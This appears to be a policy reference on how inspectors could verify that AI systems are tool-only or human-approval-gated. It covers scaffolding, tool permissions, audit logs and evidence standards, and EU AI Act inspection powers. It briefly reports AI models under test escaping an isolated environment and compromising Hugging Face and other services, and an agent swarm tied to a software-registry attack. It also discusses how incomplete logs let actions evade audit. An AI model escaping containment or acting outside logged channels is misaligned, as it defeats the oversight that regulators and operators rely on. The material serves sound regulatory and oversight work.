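# What regulators can observe to verify claims about an AI system's architecture

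## What a tool-only or approval-gated rule asks an inspector to check

Governments can regulate artificial intelligence (AI) by limiting how people build and connect systems, as well as by penalising harm afterwards. A tool-only rule legally requires a system to answer when asked and take no action in the world. An approval-gated rule legally requires a person to approve each action of a stated kind before it takes effect. To enforce either rule, an inspector has to find out how a system works in daily use, and the companies that build and run it hold nearly all the evidence. Engineers also use "tool" to mean a single function that a model can call, such as a web search, but "tool-only" describes the whole system.

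### The parts of a system and who holds them

An insurance broker might buy an assistant to read customer letters and draft email replies. The assistant is built around a language model, a neural network with billions or trillions of numbers, called model weights, that determine its output for a given input. Training adjusts these numbers step by step until the network scores well on its training task. The weights are stored in a file, and other software has to load them, supply text and collect the output.

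That other software is the scaffolding (some engineers say "harness"). When an employee types "answer the letter about the flood claim", the scaffolding assembles an input from its standing instructions, the employee's words and a list of available functions. The model may then output a tool call, a short piece of structured text that names a function and its details, such as "read file" and the name of the letter. The scaffolding checks whether the assistant has permission to use that function on that file, runs it, adds the letter's contents to the input and runs the model again. The next output might be another tool call or the finished draft. Once the draft appears on the employee's screen, the scaffolding waits. The model never accesses the folder directly, because the scaffolding does so through ordinary code, which can write each step to a deployment log.

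Suppose the provider, the company that developed the assistant, sells it as an online service and rents machines from a cloud host. The broker is the deployer, the organisation that uses the system in its own work. The parts would then be located roughly as follows.

| Part | In the email assistant | Who holds it in this example |
|---|---|---|
| Model weights | A large file of numbers | The provider, with a copy on the cloud host's machines |
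| Scaffolding | The program that builds inputs, runs tool calls and decides when to stop | The provider, plus any additions the broker has written |
| Tool calls | "Read this letter", "save this draft" | They pass through the provider's scaffolding to the broker's file and mail systems |
| Tool permissions | Read access to one folder, no right to send | The broker sets them, within the options the provider offers |
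| Deployment logs | Inputs, outputs, tool calls, times | The provider has most of them; the broker's mail server and the cloud host keep records of their own |

Other arrangements are common. A broker that runs a model with public weights on its own computers would hold the items in every row of the table. In the arrangement above, though, an inspector who visits only the provider will miss the permissions. An executive at the security company KnowBe4 makes the same point about responsibility in TechRadar's *When AI agents go rogue, the law doesn't disappear*, saying that the deploying organisation decides what an agent can access, which tools it can use and in what environment it runs. The lawyer Matthias Artzt and the AI researcher John deVadoss argue in *Agentic AI Is acting, but the law still assumes humans* that harm rarely traces back to one defective part and tends to come from the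 interaction of models, prompts, company data and external tools. An inspector who checks only one row, whichever it is, can therefore find nothing wrong with a system that breaks the rule.

### The same weights in three systems

The broker could run the same file of weights, unchanged, in three ways. With no functions attached, it is a chatbot, and the employee pastes in a letter, reads the reply and does the rest by hand. If the scaffolding includes a "send email" function but holds each message until the employee clicks a button, it is an assistant that waits for approval. If the broker removes the button and adds a timer that starts the program whenever a new letter arrives, it is an agent that answers customers overnight.

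*It Wasn't Me, It Was My AI Agent* (2026), by the law firm Dickinson Wright, distinguishes a chatbot, which replies and then does nothing until the user writes again, from an agent, which plans a whole task and works through it step by step, sometimes for hours with nobody watching. To do this, an agent needs credentials, accounts and sometimes payment details. The credentials are useful to an inspector because somebody had to issue them and another system had to accept them.

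### Aguirre's proposal

The best-known case for keeping AI systems as tools is *Keep the Future Human* (2025), a long essay by the physicist Anthony Aguirre on how governments could prevent the development of AI that replaces people. Aguirre directs the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on AI risk, but wrote the essay in his own name. He defines Tool AI as "a controllable tool for human use, rather than an uncontrollable rival or replacement", and distinguishes it from other AI by three properties: autonomy (independence of action), generality (breadth of scope) and intelligence (competence at cognitive tasks). He considers AI dangerous when it is strong in all three, a combination he calls the triple intersection, and Tool AI is AI that stays outside it.

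This makes Tool AI a much broader category than a tool-only rule would allow. An auction-bidding bot acts without supervision, yet Aguirre counts it among the least problematic systems because it is neither general nor especially capable. A self-driving car is also outside the triple intersection. The category in his scheme closest to a tool-only rule is the highly capable, general but "passive" system, an oracle that gives answers and leaves action to people. For systems with some autonomy, he wants a guarantee, meaning a stated probability of failure and a reason to believe it. He hopes that formal proof will eventually supply such reasons, but concedes that today it works for quite short programs and simple properties.

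Aguirre's enforcement plan has four parts, none of which is a tool-only mandate. Governments would require companies to account for the computation they use. They would cap it at 10²⁷ arithmetic operations for training a model and 10²⁰ per second for running one. Developers of systems in the triple intersection would face strict liability, which makes them liable for harm even without proof of fault. Safety requirements would rise in tiers. Passive systems can qualify for a safe harbour, in which the developer avoids strict liability if a government agency, or an auditor it has credentialed, approves a safety case (a structured argument backed by evidence). In July 2026 his institute took up the liability part in a model bill, the Future of Life Institute's *Holding AI Companies Accountable for Catastrophic Harm* (2026).

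The essay's appendices, on the Keep the Future Human website, contain the test an inspector would have to apply. A system is passive if it is very limited in its ability to act or to perform complex multistep tasks without direct human involvement, "even under modest modification". Its autonomy is strong if it performs many-step tasks without significant oversight or "can easily be made to". A general, expert-level system with weak autonomy needs registration before training, then a safety case and independent audits before deployment, while one with strong autonomy needs a national authority's approval before training begins.

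Scaffolding, however, is a modest modification. Aguirre writes in a table of capabilities that language models "can be made agents via wrappers", yet he gives GPT-4, OpenAI's 2023 model, as an example of a system without strong autonomy. These statements are consistent only because GPT-4 was bad at long tasks. In March 2025 he explained that general systems had stayed tool-like largely because they were not competent enough to be trusted with complex actions. That reason is much weaker now. In a footnote he grants that it may be hard to build a very general and capable system that can't easily be made autonomous, and he suggests training models with limited planning ability or training them to avoid questions about action. Without such a remedy, few leading models could now count as passive on his test.

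Aguirre also would enforce limits mainly through hardware. In *How to not build AGI*, a chapter of *Keep the Future Human*, he argues that an auditor can count computation and that chips are scarce and hard to make, whereas software crosses borders easily and "can be instantly modified". This counts against tool-only rules, because they regulate software.

### A working definition of tool-only

A definition that an inspector can apply has to concern the system as somebody has set it up, since what it might become after modification has no clear limit. The following one is this reference's own. A system is tool-only if it meets four conditions:

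1. No action without a request. Every run begins with a request from a person; a timer, an incoming email or another program cannot start one.
2. Output only to a person. The system's answer goes to someone who reads or hears it, and no other program acts on it first.
3. No tool call with outside effects. The system may read and calculate. It may not send, pay, delete, publish or change anything outside its own session.
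4. No loop that continues unattended. When it has answered, the system stops, and a fixed limit on time or steps ends any run that has not finished.

An inspector can check the four conditions against, in order, the list of events that can start a run, the places where output goes, the list of functions with their permissions, and the code that ends the loop. The conditions work only together. A system with no functions satisfies the third condition but can still cause payments if the broker feeds its answers into a program that pays claims, which the second condition rules out.

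The rule allows the email assistant to read the folder and show a draft on screen. On a strict reading, it does not allow the assistant to save the draft in the employee's mailbox, because that changes an account outside the session and other software might send the draft. A lawmaker could exempt drafts, but the rule would have to state the exemption. Web searches raise a similar problem, since the address of a requested page can carry information out of the company. For the fourth condition, the lawmaker needs to set a number, because a ban on any repetition would also cover "reasoning" models such as OpenAI's o1, which make many passes over a single question before they answer.

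The drawback of this definition is that it ignores capability. The broker's assistant may comply even if a programmer could turn it into an agent in an afternoon. Aguirre's wording about modification would cover that possibility.

### A working definition of approval-gated

An approval-gated system may act, so the conditions concern the step between the model's output and its effect. This definition, too, is this reference's own:

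1. The rule lists the kinds of action that need approval, for instance any message to a customer or any payment.
2. No listed action can run before an approval exists, and software outside the model enforces this.
3. A person who is able to refuse decides on each action separately.
4. The action that runs is the one that the person saw and approved.

Instructing the model to ask before sending does not meet the second condition, because nothing blocks the tool call if the model makes it without asking. For the third, an inspector can use Artzt and deVadoss's standard, which requires that the person have the information, authority and time to stop or correct an action before harm occurs. A button marked "approve all for today" would fail that standard. The fourth condition is not met if the scaffolding changes the recipient or the attachment after the person clicks to approve.

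An inspector has more to check under an approval-gated rule than under a tool-only rule. Under a tool-only rule, the employee sends the email, and the assistant has no password for the mail server. Under an approval-gated rule, the assistant holds that password all day, so a fault in the gate is enough for a message to go out without approval.

### Whether any jurisdiction has a tool-only rule

A search for an enacted tool-only rule found none, but it was short and relied heavily on American sources, so it is weak evidence about China or the European Union. The most direct support is a report by the trade outlet Forkast that, as of 2026, no country had enacted a single comprehensive statute on AI agents. A narrower law could still contain a tool-only clause, and the Institute for Law & AI counts over 1,200 AI bills that American state lawmakers introduced in 2025, almost 150 of which became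 law. The American laws in a guide by the law firm DLA Piper mainly impose transparency duties, prohibit deceptive uses of generative AI and address algorithmic discrimination. Some existing laws require a person's approval for particular uses.

Two proposed American bills would regulate AI without requiring any system to be tool-only. Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced the most sweeping American bill of 2026, the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, in September. Neither chamber's version has become law, as The Standard's *Democrat calls for AI development pause and superintelligence ban* reports. The House version defines an advanced system by the computation spent on training it, at least 10²⁵ operations, and superintelligence by what a system can do. Advanced systems would need federal approval before deployment, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Sen.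 Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026), which describes the bill as unlikely to pass Congress. According to a summary quoted in MeriTalk's *Sen. Sanders Introduces Bill to Ban Superintelligent AI*, the ban also covers systems that somebody "can easily" modify to show the forbidden capabilities, a test much like Aguirre's. The second bill, the AI Agent Accountability Act, would make builders and users of agents liable when the agents hack something, according to Dickinson Wright.

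### What the developer knows and the inspector does not

Under either rule the inspector starts out knowing less than the developer, and the gap takes three forms that call for different remedies.

Developers sometimes do not disclose what they know about their systems. Aguirre observes that AI companies have information the public lacks, and in some cases already have the next generation of systems. He could not describe the architecture of Deep Research, OpenAI's research agent, because the company had not published it. Legal powers to demand documents are meant to obtain such undisclosed information, and they work better where developers have reasons to be truthful.

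Sometimes the developer does not know either. OpenAI trained GPT-4 to generate text, and it developed abilities that its trainers had not predicted. A system's actions can also become hard to trace once it is in use. In Harvard Magazine's *Who Is Accountable for the Acts of AI Systems?*, Jordi Weinstock of Harvard's Berkman Klein Center describes an agent that splits a task among thousands of subagents, which makes it hard for any human to reconstruct the chain of decisions. In May 2026, an attack with hundreds of packages hit RubyGems, a public software registry. Outside researchers later tied the attack to a swarm of OpenAI agents, and OpenAI says it is investigating. Demanding documents achieves little in such a case because nobody has written the answer down, so the inspector needs tests, or records that another party made at the time.

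An outsider may not be able to tell whether a company withheld an incident or didn't know about it. OpenAI disclosed in July 2026 that models under test had escaped an isolated environment and compromised Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. MeriTalk reports that the company later acknowledged that the models had also accessed four other services. An outsider can't determine from that sequence alone whether OpenAI knew about the four when it made its first disclosure.

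The remaining gap is that the system can change after the check. The provider can replace the weights without changing the product name, or release new scaffolding overnight. The broker's administrator can use a settings page to let the assistant send mail. Even if nobody lies, the inspector's file will then accurately describe only the system that was running on the day of the visit.

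## Turning the rule into claims that records can settle

An inspector who asks the broker about its assistant may hear that "a person approves every external email" or that "this system takes no actions". Nobody can check either claim as worded, so the inspector has to start by rewriting it. The email claim, for example, doesn't specify what period it covers, whether a click in a chat window counts as approval, or which record would show that an approval was missing.

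Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Auditable Claims about AI Agents*, adapt a method for this from accountancy. They call a claim auditable when it specifies four things before anyone reaches a verdict:

1. The policy and its version, meaning the exact text that the actions have to satisfy.
2. The actions and the period that the claim covers.
3. The records that would settle the claim, which the inspector must be able to obtain, and the writer of each one.
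4. The decision rule, which says what the records must show for each verdict.

Accountants working under the international standard ISAE 3000 ask similar questions before they agree to vouch for a company's statement, including whether the criteria are suitable and whether they can obtain the evidence. Fixing the rule early also stops a company from reading its own logs and then choosing a test that it passes. An auditor cannot check the claim "Our agent is safe" because it specifies none of the four. Keep the Future Human's *Engineering the future* says that people should be "deeply and centrally involved" in what a system does. That may be a good design principle, but it has the same problem, and an inspector would first need a list of the decisions that people have to make.

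### Three verdicts

Records support a claim that every action met a policy when they show that the inspector has seen every action in scope and that each one conforms. They contradict the claim when they establish that at least one authenticated action broke the policy. If the violation is that something is missing, such as an approval, the record that should contain it must be complete for the relevant period. In all other cases the claim is undecidable, and the inspector names the record that would have settled it.

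*Auditable Agents* (Nian, Yuan and colleagues, 2026), an earlier framework by an overlapping team, proves that if a log's format lacks even one field that a policy depends on, nobody can tell from the log whether the policy was followed, however many events it records. For example, a log with no field for approvals can't be used to check a rule that payments need prior approval.

Regulators can use a configuration, such as the list of functions an agent may call, to check what a system could do, but they need a run record to check what it did. For example, they can't tell from an approval setting that was switched on all month whether anybody approved the email of 6 March.

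### One email claim in five states of evidence

Zhao and colleagues illustrate the method with a firm whose agent reads one folder of documents, summarises them and emails them out. They invented the records for teaching, ran no agent, and say they did not test the method. They think a proper test would involve planting known violations, deleting some records, and counting correct verdicts and false accusations.

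The firm states that a person approves every external email. The rewritten claim looks like this:

| Element | Entry |
|---|---|
| Policy and version | P-7, version 3: every email with an attachment that leaves the firm must fall within a grant that names the recipient and the attachment, and a signed-in person must approve the grant before sending |
| Actions and period | All of the agent's emails to outside addresses in March 2026 that carried an attachment |
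| Records and writers | The agent writes its own log, the authorisation server writes the grant log, and the mail gateway writes the delivery log |
| Decision rule | The three verdicts above, with the delivery log as evidence that no email is missing |

A grant is a permission, and the authorisation server is the program that issues it. The mail gateway is a machine that every outgoing email must pass through. The server and the gateway both identify an attachment by its hash, a short fingerprint that changes if the file changes.

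The rewritten claim is narrower than the firm's sentence because it ignores emails without attachments. It also lets a person approve several documents for one recipient at once. Zhao and colleagues defend this by arguing that constant confirmation may lead people to trust the machine too readily, while a limited batch can still be checked. However, the working definition of an approval-gated system requires a person to decide on each action separately. The firm could therefore satisfy P-7 and still break a law that uses this definition, so an inspector should take the policy from the legal rule rather than the company's handbook.

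In State A, the inspector has only the configuration. It includes an approval step and lets the agent email any address, although the agent's task involves one outside lawyer. This is useful for assessing the agent's permissions, but the inspector can't use it to settle the claim about March, because a configuration contains no emails.

State B supplies all three records for one email sent on 4 March. The authorisation server logged at 10:02:11 that a user named Alvarez approved a grant for this recipient and this attachment. The agent logged the email three seconds later under the same grant, and the gateway logged the delivery at 10:02:15 with a hash it computed itself. The three records match, and a separate system wrote each one, so this email met P-7. For the claim to hold, the records must also match for every other delivery that month.

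In State C, an email went to a press address on 6 March, and the gateway logged the delivery. The agent's log contains a confirmation from its own chat interface, under Alvarez's account, but names no grant. The authorisation server's log is complete for the period and holds no grant that covers the email. This one email contradicts the claim for the whole month. The confirmation doesn't change that, because P-7 requires a grant and the audited side wrote the confirmation. Zhao and colleagues cite AIMS, a draft internet standard on agent identity, according to which such confirmations "do not by themselves constitute authorization". Alvarez may well have wanted to send the email, but the verdict doesn't determine that.

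In State D, the agent's log entry for another email lists no grant and lacks the identifier that would link it to other logs. The firm lost the server's log for that hour when it moved its storage. A grant may have existed, so the verdict on this email is undecidable, and reporting a violation would be an error. The inspector reports the lost log separately, as a failure of record-keeping.

In State E, the agent's log has a valid signature and forms a hash chain, in which each entry includes a hash of the one before. The log lists three emails, but the gateway shows four from the agent's account. The agent may have sent the fourth through a path that isn't logged, the log may be missing an entry, or a person may have used the same account. No grant matches the fourth email, but the verdict is undecidable until another record shows who sent it.

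### Why identical records force an undecidable verdict

These verdicts follow from an argument about possible histories of the month, each of which includes the events and the records they left. A decision rule is sound if it never returns a wrong "supported" or "contradicted". If two possible histories leave the same records, but the claim is true in one and false in the other, a sound rule must return "undecidable" in both (the same-records lemma).

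The rule uses only the records, which are the same in both histories, so it returns the same verdict for both. That verdict must be "undecidable", because "supported" would be wrong in the history where the claim is false and "contradicted" would be wrong in the one where it is true.

Zhao and colleagues use the lemma to derive three necessary conditions for a claim to be supported. The first is coverage. Suppose the claim is true and the inspector reads only the agent's log. If the agent had sent one more email that month, without approval, and left it out of its log, the claim would be false but the log would be identical. The inspector therefore can never call the claim supported from that log alone. Support needs a record that the extra email would have changed, such as the gateway's log. The inspector should compare the two logs in both directions, because tracing from the gateway's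 log to the agent's finds omissions, and tracing back finds entries for emails that were never sent.

Authorisation has to cover the action's arguments, such as an email's recipient, because they determine its effect. If only the agent recorded the approval, or if the independent log shows an approved "send email" without a recipient, the same records could exist even if nobody had approved this recipient. By the lemma, the records then cannot support the firm's claim about approvals. The AIMS draft requires seven fields in an audit log, including the requested action but not its recipient, so a firm could record all seven and still be unable to support that claim.

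The remaining condition is that the log must be complete as well as have integrity. A log has integrity if nobody has altered its entries, and it is complete if every event has an entry. Signatures and hash chains protect integrity, but a log that omits an email still passes verification because the omission changes no signature and breaks no chain. An outsider's copy of the latest hash doesn't reveal the omission either, because it exposes only later edits. In the *Hearsay* experiment, which Zhao and colleagues cite, a hash chain flagged none of 28 planted omissions and fabrications.

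Designers of logging systems differ in how openly they acknowledge this limit. *Agent Flight Recorder* (2026) describes a tamper-evident recorder but explicitly excludes completeness from its goals, because the recorder can't guarantee that every event reaches it. *HANSARD* (2026) proposes witnesses, separate programs that number each model call and tool call in sequence, so that a missing entry leaves a visible gap. This works only on channels that pass through a witness. *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* (2026) makes the stronger claim that its record of every decision is "complete by construction". Even if that is true of the decisions the architecture handles, an inspector would need separate evidence that the agent can't act outside it.

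### Refuting is easier than supporting

One email was enough to contradict the March claim, and no further record could have reversed that verdict. To support the claim, the inspector would have needed a grant for every delivery and a reason to believe that no email could bypass the gateway. An inspector can therefore call a claim supported only if the records would have shown any violation.

This gives a company with something to hide a reason to keep poor records. If its grant log is incomplete, the absence of a grant from the log can't contradict its claim, and the worst verdict it faces is "undecidable". A law that punished only contradicted claims would reward poor record-keeping. Lawmakers could require specific records and penalise gaps in them, whatever the verdict on the claim. Zhao and colleagues leave open whether a gap in the records should ever count as a violation.

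### When the assumptions fail

The proofs assume that the authorisation server and the gateway accurately record what passes through them, that the audited party cannot alter their logs, and that an approval under a signed-in account comes from the account's holder. If the gateway misses an email, the inspector may support a false claim. If a grant is missing from a server log that is supposed to be complete, the result is a false accusation, while a backdated grant hides a real violation. If a colleague gives an approval using Alvarez's password, the log records it as Alvarez's.

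The assumption is harder to satisfy for a regulator than for a firm's own auditor. In the email case, the firm's auditor is checking the agent and the team that runs it, so other teams in the firm can serve as independent writers. A regulator is inspecting the whole firm. If management can alter all three logs, none of them is independent, and by the coverage argument they can never support the claim. The firm could also add a grant for the press email afterwards. The regulator would need records written outside the firm, such as those of a commercial email provider or the recipients' mail servers.

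Another assumption of the model is that the audited party may omit actions but never invents them. Without that assumption, State C is no longer a clear violation. The gateway shows that the press email came from an account that people share, and only the agent's own entry ties the email to the agent. If that entry might be false, an employee may have sent the email, and the verdict becomes undecidable.

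Falsified records are a realistic worry. *Record Sufficiency* (Brandes, 2026) cites a survey of 100 practitioners, some of whom described colleagues who falsified records or adjusted their timing and content. Brandes also planted single defects in three synthetic decision records, producing 164 variants, and ran an automatic format check on them. The check rejected every variant that lacked a required field and accepted all the others. These tests give no error rate for real records, but they illustrate that any check that looks only at the record will accept a well-formed false one.

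### Claims for a tool-only rule

"This system takes no actions" needs the same treatment, and the working definition of tool-only already divides it into four parts. Zhao and colleagues do not discuss such a rule. Applied to the broker's assistant for the month of March, their method could give these claims, with ten minutes as an example of a time limit:

| Part of the rule | Auditable claim | Records and their writers | What would contradict it |
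|---|---|---|---|
| No action without a request | Every run began after a request from a signed-in employee | Run log (scaffolding); request log (the broker's sign-in system); log of model calls (an outside gateway) | A run with no earlier request in a complete request log |
| Output only to a person | Every answer went to an employee, and no program acted on it first | Output log (scaffolding); log of outgoing connections (network gateway); input logs of connected programs (their operators) | An answer that the claims-payment program used before any employee received it |
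| No tool call with outside effects | No tool call changed anything outside the session | Tool-call log (scaffolding); change logs of mail, file and payment systems (their operators); log of issued passwords and accounts (the sign-in system) | One email that a tool call demonstrably sent |
| No loop that continues unattended | Every run stopped when it had answered, and within ten minutes at most | Run log with start and stop times (scaffolding); timed log of model calls (an outside gateway) | A model call from the same run in its eleventh minute |

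For each claim, the policy is the text of that part of the rule in force in March. The decision rule is the same as in the email case. The broker's sign-in system counts as an independent writer only if the broker cannot alter the system's log, so a regulator may need an outside sign-in service. Coverage is the main difficulty because all four claims are that something did not happen. The provider's scaffolding writes a log for every row, but those logs cannot support a claim without a record from someone else.

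The claim about outside effects also depends on a list of the functions that count as actions. *How are AI agents used?* (2026), a study of 177,000 published tools for agents, sorts them by whether they permit perception, reasoning or action. *The Law of Stop* (2026), a legal article, draws a similar line between a system that describes an action and one that takes it. "Read file" and "send email" are easy to classify under either scheme, but the rule has to classify borderline cases, such as saved drafts, before the inspector opens the logs.

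Configurations are more useful here than in the email case. If the assistant could not change any outside system at any time in March, it changed none. The inspector would need the history of its permissions for the whole month, because the settings on the day of the visit show only that day. The history would also have to come from the systems that grant access. If only the provider keeps it, a second, undeclared copy of the assistant with wider permissions would leave the history unchanged, and the lemma applies again.

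Records are weakest at showing whether output reached a person. They can show that an answer went to an employee's account, but a program can sign in to that account and pass the answer on. If the program then acts in a system whose logs the inspector doesn't have, the inspector can't determine whether the claim is true.

Unattended loops are hard to count because a long job that saves its notes and resumes under a new identifier looks like several short runs. The inspector has to match each run to its own request. Nian and colleagues add that a gap in a log can mean either that a phase never happened or that nobody recorded it, and they suggest marking the start and end of each phase explicitly. In their measurements, checking each action before it ran and writing a tamper-evident record added a median of 8.3 milliseconds, which suggests that such record-keeping need not slow a system much.

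## What regulators can demand, and the documents they receive

An inspector who has turned a rule into auditable claims still needs legal powers to demand the records that show whether those claims are true. The European Union's 2024 AI Act sets out these powers in unusual detail. The European Commission, the EU's executive, enforces part of the Act through its AI Office, which gained its enforcement powers on 2 August 2026. National authorities enforce most of the rules on finished AI systems (Help Net Security, *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope*, 2026).

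The Act contains no tool-only rule and no general requirement that a person approve what an AI system does. The Commission therefore can't use its powers to enforce either, but those powers show how much a legislature has been willing to let a regulator inspect.

### Documents first, then the model

The Commission's widest powers concern general-purpose AI models, such as OpenAI's GPT and Anthropic's Claude, which can perform many kinds of task and be built into other companies' products. Under Article 91, the Commission can ask the provider of such a model for the documentation the Act already requires and any further information it needs to assess the provider's compliance. The request must state its legal basis and purpose, a deadline, and the fines for incorrect, incomplete or misleading answers. Lawyers may reply for a company, but the company remains responsible for what they leave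 out (European Commission, *Article 91*).

The Commission can ask only for what it needs to check compliance with the Act. Providers of the most advanced models have to address the risk of losing control of them, so the Commission could ask how a provider limits what its agents do. It would have a weaker case for demanding the list of functions in an insurance broker's email assistant, because the Act doesn't forbid the assistant to send email. A legislature that adopted a tool-only rule would also need to extend the power to demand information.

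The European Commission's *Article 92* text allows the AI Office to examine the model itself when information gathered under Article 91 is insufficient to assess compliance, or when it is investigating systemic risks, meaning large-scale harms from the most capable models. The Office has to consult the AI Board, which represents the member states, and it may appoint independent experts. The Commission can then request access through an API (application programming interface, which lets one program send requests to another) or through other technical means, including source code.

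Article 92 doesn't mention model weights. In July 2026, the European Commission supplied a longer list in Article 2 of *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755*. The last column below is an interpretation of how each item could help check a tool-only or approval-gated rule.

| Item in Article 2 | What the Commission gets | Possible use for an inspector |
|---|---|---|
| APIs | A way to send inputs and read outputs | Testing whether the model outputs tool calls when a program offers it functions |
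| Source code | The text of the provider's programs | Finding the code that holds an action until a person approves it, if the request covers that code |
| Model weights | A copy of the weights file | Running the model on other machines; the file contains no tool permissions |
| Hosting infrastructure | The machines and software that run the model | Finding out which programs connect to the model and which version is running |
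| Inspecting and modifying system state | The ability to read and change what the system holds in memory during an interaction | Removing a stored approval halfway through a test to see whether the action still runs |
| Employee-level access | Any level of access that the provider's own staff have, and possibly more | Using internal tools and settings that customers never see |
| Switching off logging | A halt to the provider's recording of the Commission's access | Testing the model without revealing the test questions |

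The Commission must request this access through a decision that specifies the technical means, components, conditions and time limit, and what it requests must be appropriate to the aims of the evaluation. The Commission can also set minimum speeds, so a provider can't comply by offering a connection too slow for serious testing. The provider must make sure that no technical or other constraint materially impedes the evaluation.

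The Commission may require a provider to switch off logging only as far as needed to protect the integrity and confidentiality of the evaluation. A provider that could read the test questions in the logs might train its model on them before the next round. But without logs, the Commission's own notes may be the only record of the test, and a provider that disputes the result would have nothing to check them against. If the provider's safety software reads the same logs, switching them off could also change how the system behaves during the test.

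The list is broad, but it covers access to a general-purpose model and doesn't mention scaffolding, tool permissions or approval screens. The Commission could argue that "hosting infrastructure" or "system state" includes scaffolding that the provider runs on the same machines. It couldn't argue this about the broker's mail server, where somebody decides whether the assistant may send anything.

### Who may inspect the scaffolding

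Scaffolding comes under the Act's rules on AI systems, and who inspects it depends on who built the system. In July 2026 the EU changed how inspections are divided through the Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments. Under the European Commission's text of the amended *Article 75*, responsibility for inspecting the email assistant would normally be divided as follows.

| Who built the scaffolding | Example | Who supervises it |
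|---|---|---|
| The model's own provider, or a company in the same group | The company that trained the model also sells the assistant | The AI Office alone |
| Another firm | A software company builds the assistant on a model it licenses | A national market surveillance authority |
| The deployer | The broker writes its own program around a licensed model | A national market surveillance authority |

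The AI Office also supervises systems that are part of very large online platforms or search engines. It is not the exclusive supervisor of certain systems, even if the model's provider built them. These include systems in products under EU safety law, in critical infrastructure and in the administration of justice. Systems provided by police, border authorities and financial institutions can also fall outside its remit. It supervises deployers only when they are also the provider or belong to the provider's group.

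Suppose the broker buys the assistant from the company that trained the model and then changes its permissions. The AI Office can examine the provider's scaffolding, but the national authority has to examine the broker. If the approval button is in the provider's program and the right to send mail is in the broker's settings, neither authority can check the whole approval gate alone. The national authority can ask the AI Office to investigate the provider, but the AI Office has up to four months to say whether it will, and the provider could replace its scaffolding many times in that period.

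Once it acts, the AI Office has stronger powers over systems than those listed for models. A new Article 75a, reproduced in ai-act-law.eu's *Art. 75a AI Act Supervisory and enforcement powers of the AI Office*, lets it order companies to give access to their AI systems and explain them. It can also order them to keep all the data and documents needed to assess compliance, which would help preserve evidence during the four-month wait if the order came early. Its officials may carry out remote inspections or enter business premises, copy records, seal rooms and question staff. But they can only enter premises in the EU, and much of the evidence about American developers' systems is likely to be elsewhere. National courts may also have to authorise an entry.

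The AI Office can ask for information about a system by simple request or by formal decision. A company may ignore a simple request, but if it replies, the reply must not be incorrect or misleading. An incomplete answer can lead to a fine only if the AI Office asked by formal decision. An inspector who wants a full list of tool permissions should request it by formal decision, since a company could answer a simple request truthfully but leave out an important permission.

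The AI Office also has the powers of national authorities under a 2019 EU regulation on product safety checks, which include buying samples under a cover identity and reverse-engineering them. The European Commission's *Article 74* text allows authorities to do this remotely. For software, an inspector could subscribe to the assistant as an ordinary customer and test it. A covert purchase doesn't depend on the provider's honesty, but it shows only the settings of the inspector's account.

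For systems whose uses the Act classes as high-risk and regulates strictly, a national authority can demand full access to the provider's documentation and to its training, validation and testing data. It can demand source code only if it needs the code to assess whether the system meets the high-risk requirements, and only after it has exhausted checks based on data and documentation or found them insufficient. This order suits a test for biased decisions, which an authority can often run on the system's outputs. It is less suitable for checking an approval gate, because the gate may work in every test while the code still contains another path that runs the action without approval.

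National authorities may also lack information about the model inside a system that another firm built. If this prevents an authority from finishing its investigation of a high-risk system, the AI Office must supply the information within 30 days. The AI Office supplies only what it considers relevant, though, and its officials haven't seen the rest of the authority's case.

### What the required documents contain

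Under Annex XI of the Act, providers of general-purpose models must document, among other things, the model's architecture and number of parameters, the format of its inputs and outputs, its training process and data, and the technical means for building it into a system. "Architecture" here means the design of the neural network, such as how its layers connect, and the same network can run in a chatbot or an unattended agent. An inspector could read all of this documentation without learning whether any of a system's actions require a person's approval.

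For models with systemic risk, Annex XI also requires a description of the system architecture that explains how software components feed into each other. This is much closer to what an inspector needs, but providers must supply it only "where applicable", and the annex doesn't specify when that is.

Model providers send the AI Office some documents without being asked. The European Commission's guidance to providers lists notifications that a model has systemic risk, reports of serious incidents, safety and security frameworks, and model reports. The frameworks and model reports come from a voluntary code of practice, which companies can follow to demonstrate compliance. *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators* (Soares, 2026) reports that Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI signed the code and Meta did not.

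The fullest description of a system is the technical documentation for high-risk systems. The European Commission's *Annex IV* text requires it to explain how the software components fit together, how the system interacts with outside hardware and software, and which ready-made models or tools from other companies the provider used. The documentation must also include the system's version and its relation to earlier ones, changes to the system over its lifetime, test reports dated and signed by the people responsible, and an assessment of the human oversight measures that the Act separately requires.

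Annex IV only partly covers the four conditions for a tool-only system. The description of interactions with outside software should reveal whether another program receives the system's output. It might also reveal that the assistant connects to a mail server, but no item requires a list of functions with the permissions for each. A provider could write that the assistant "works with the customer's mail software", which would be true whether it reads mail or sends it. No item specifically requires the provider to say which events can start a run, or what limit on time or steps ends it. A lawmaker could close these gaps by adding a few lines to the annex.

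Even a complete document would describe only how the provider designed the system, not what the system did in operation. But it can provide strong evidence against the provider's claims. If the provider's diagram contains a path that sends email without approval, the diagram contradicts any claim that the documented version has no such path, unless the provider can show that the diagram is wrong.

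Few inspectors can demand this documentation yet. The Omnibus postponed the high-risk rules from August 2026 to 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems in fields such as employment, education and access to essential services, and to 2 August 2028 for systems in regulated products. Systems already on sale have further protection. According to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, if one unit was lawfully on the market before the relevant date, other units of the same type and model also benefit from the grace period. The email assistant probably wouldn't be high-risk, because the Act assigns that status mainly by field of use and doesn't list drafting replies to customers. A tool-only rule would need documentation duties that depend on what a system can do.

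### Fines for a missing or false answer

The maximum fine depends on whether the question concerns a model or a system. A model provider that ignores a request, gives an incorrect, incomplete or misleading answer, or obstructs an evaluation can be fined up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. The maximum for false or incomplete information about an AI system is €7.5 million or 1%, according to a law-firm article on Mondaq. For a company with a turnover of €20 billion, the percentages are equal to €600 million and €200 million.

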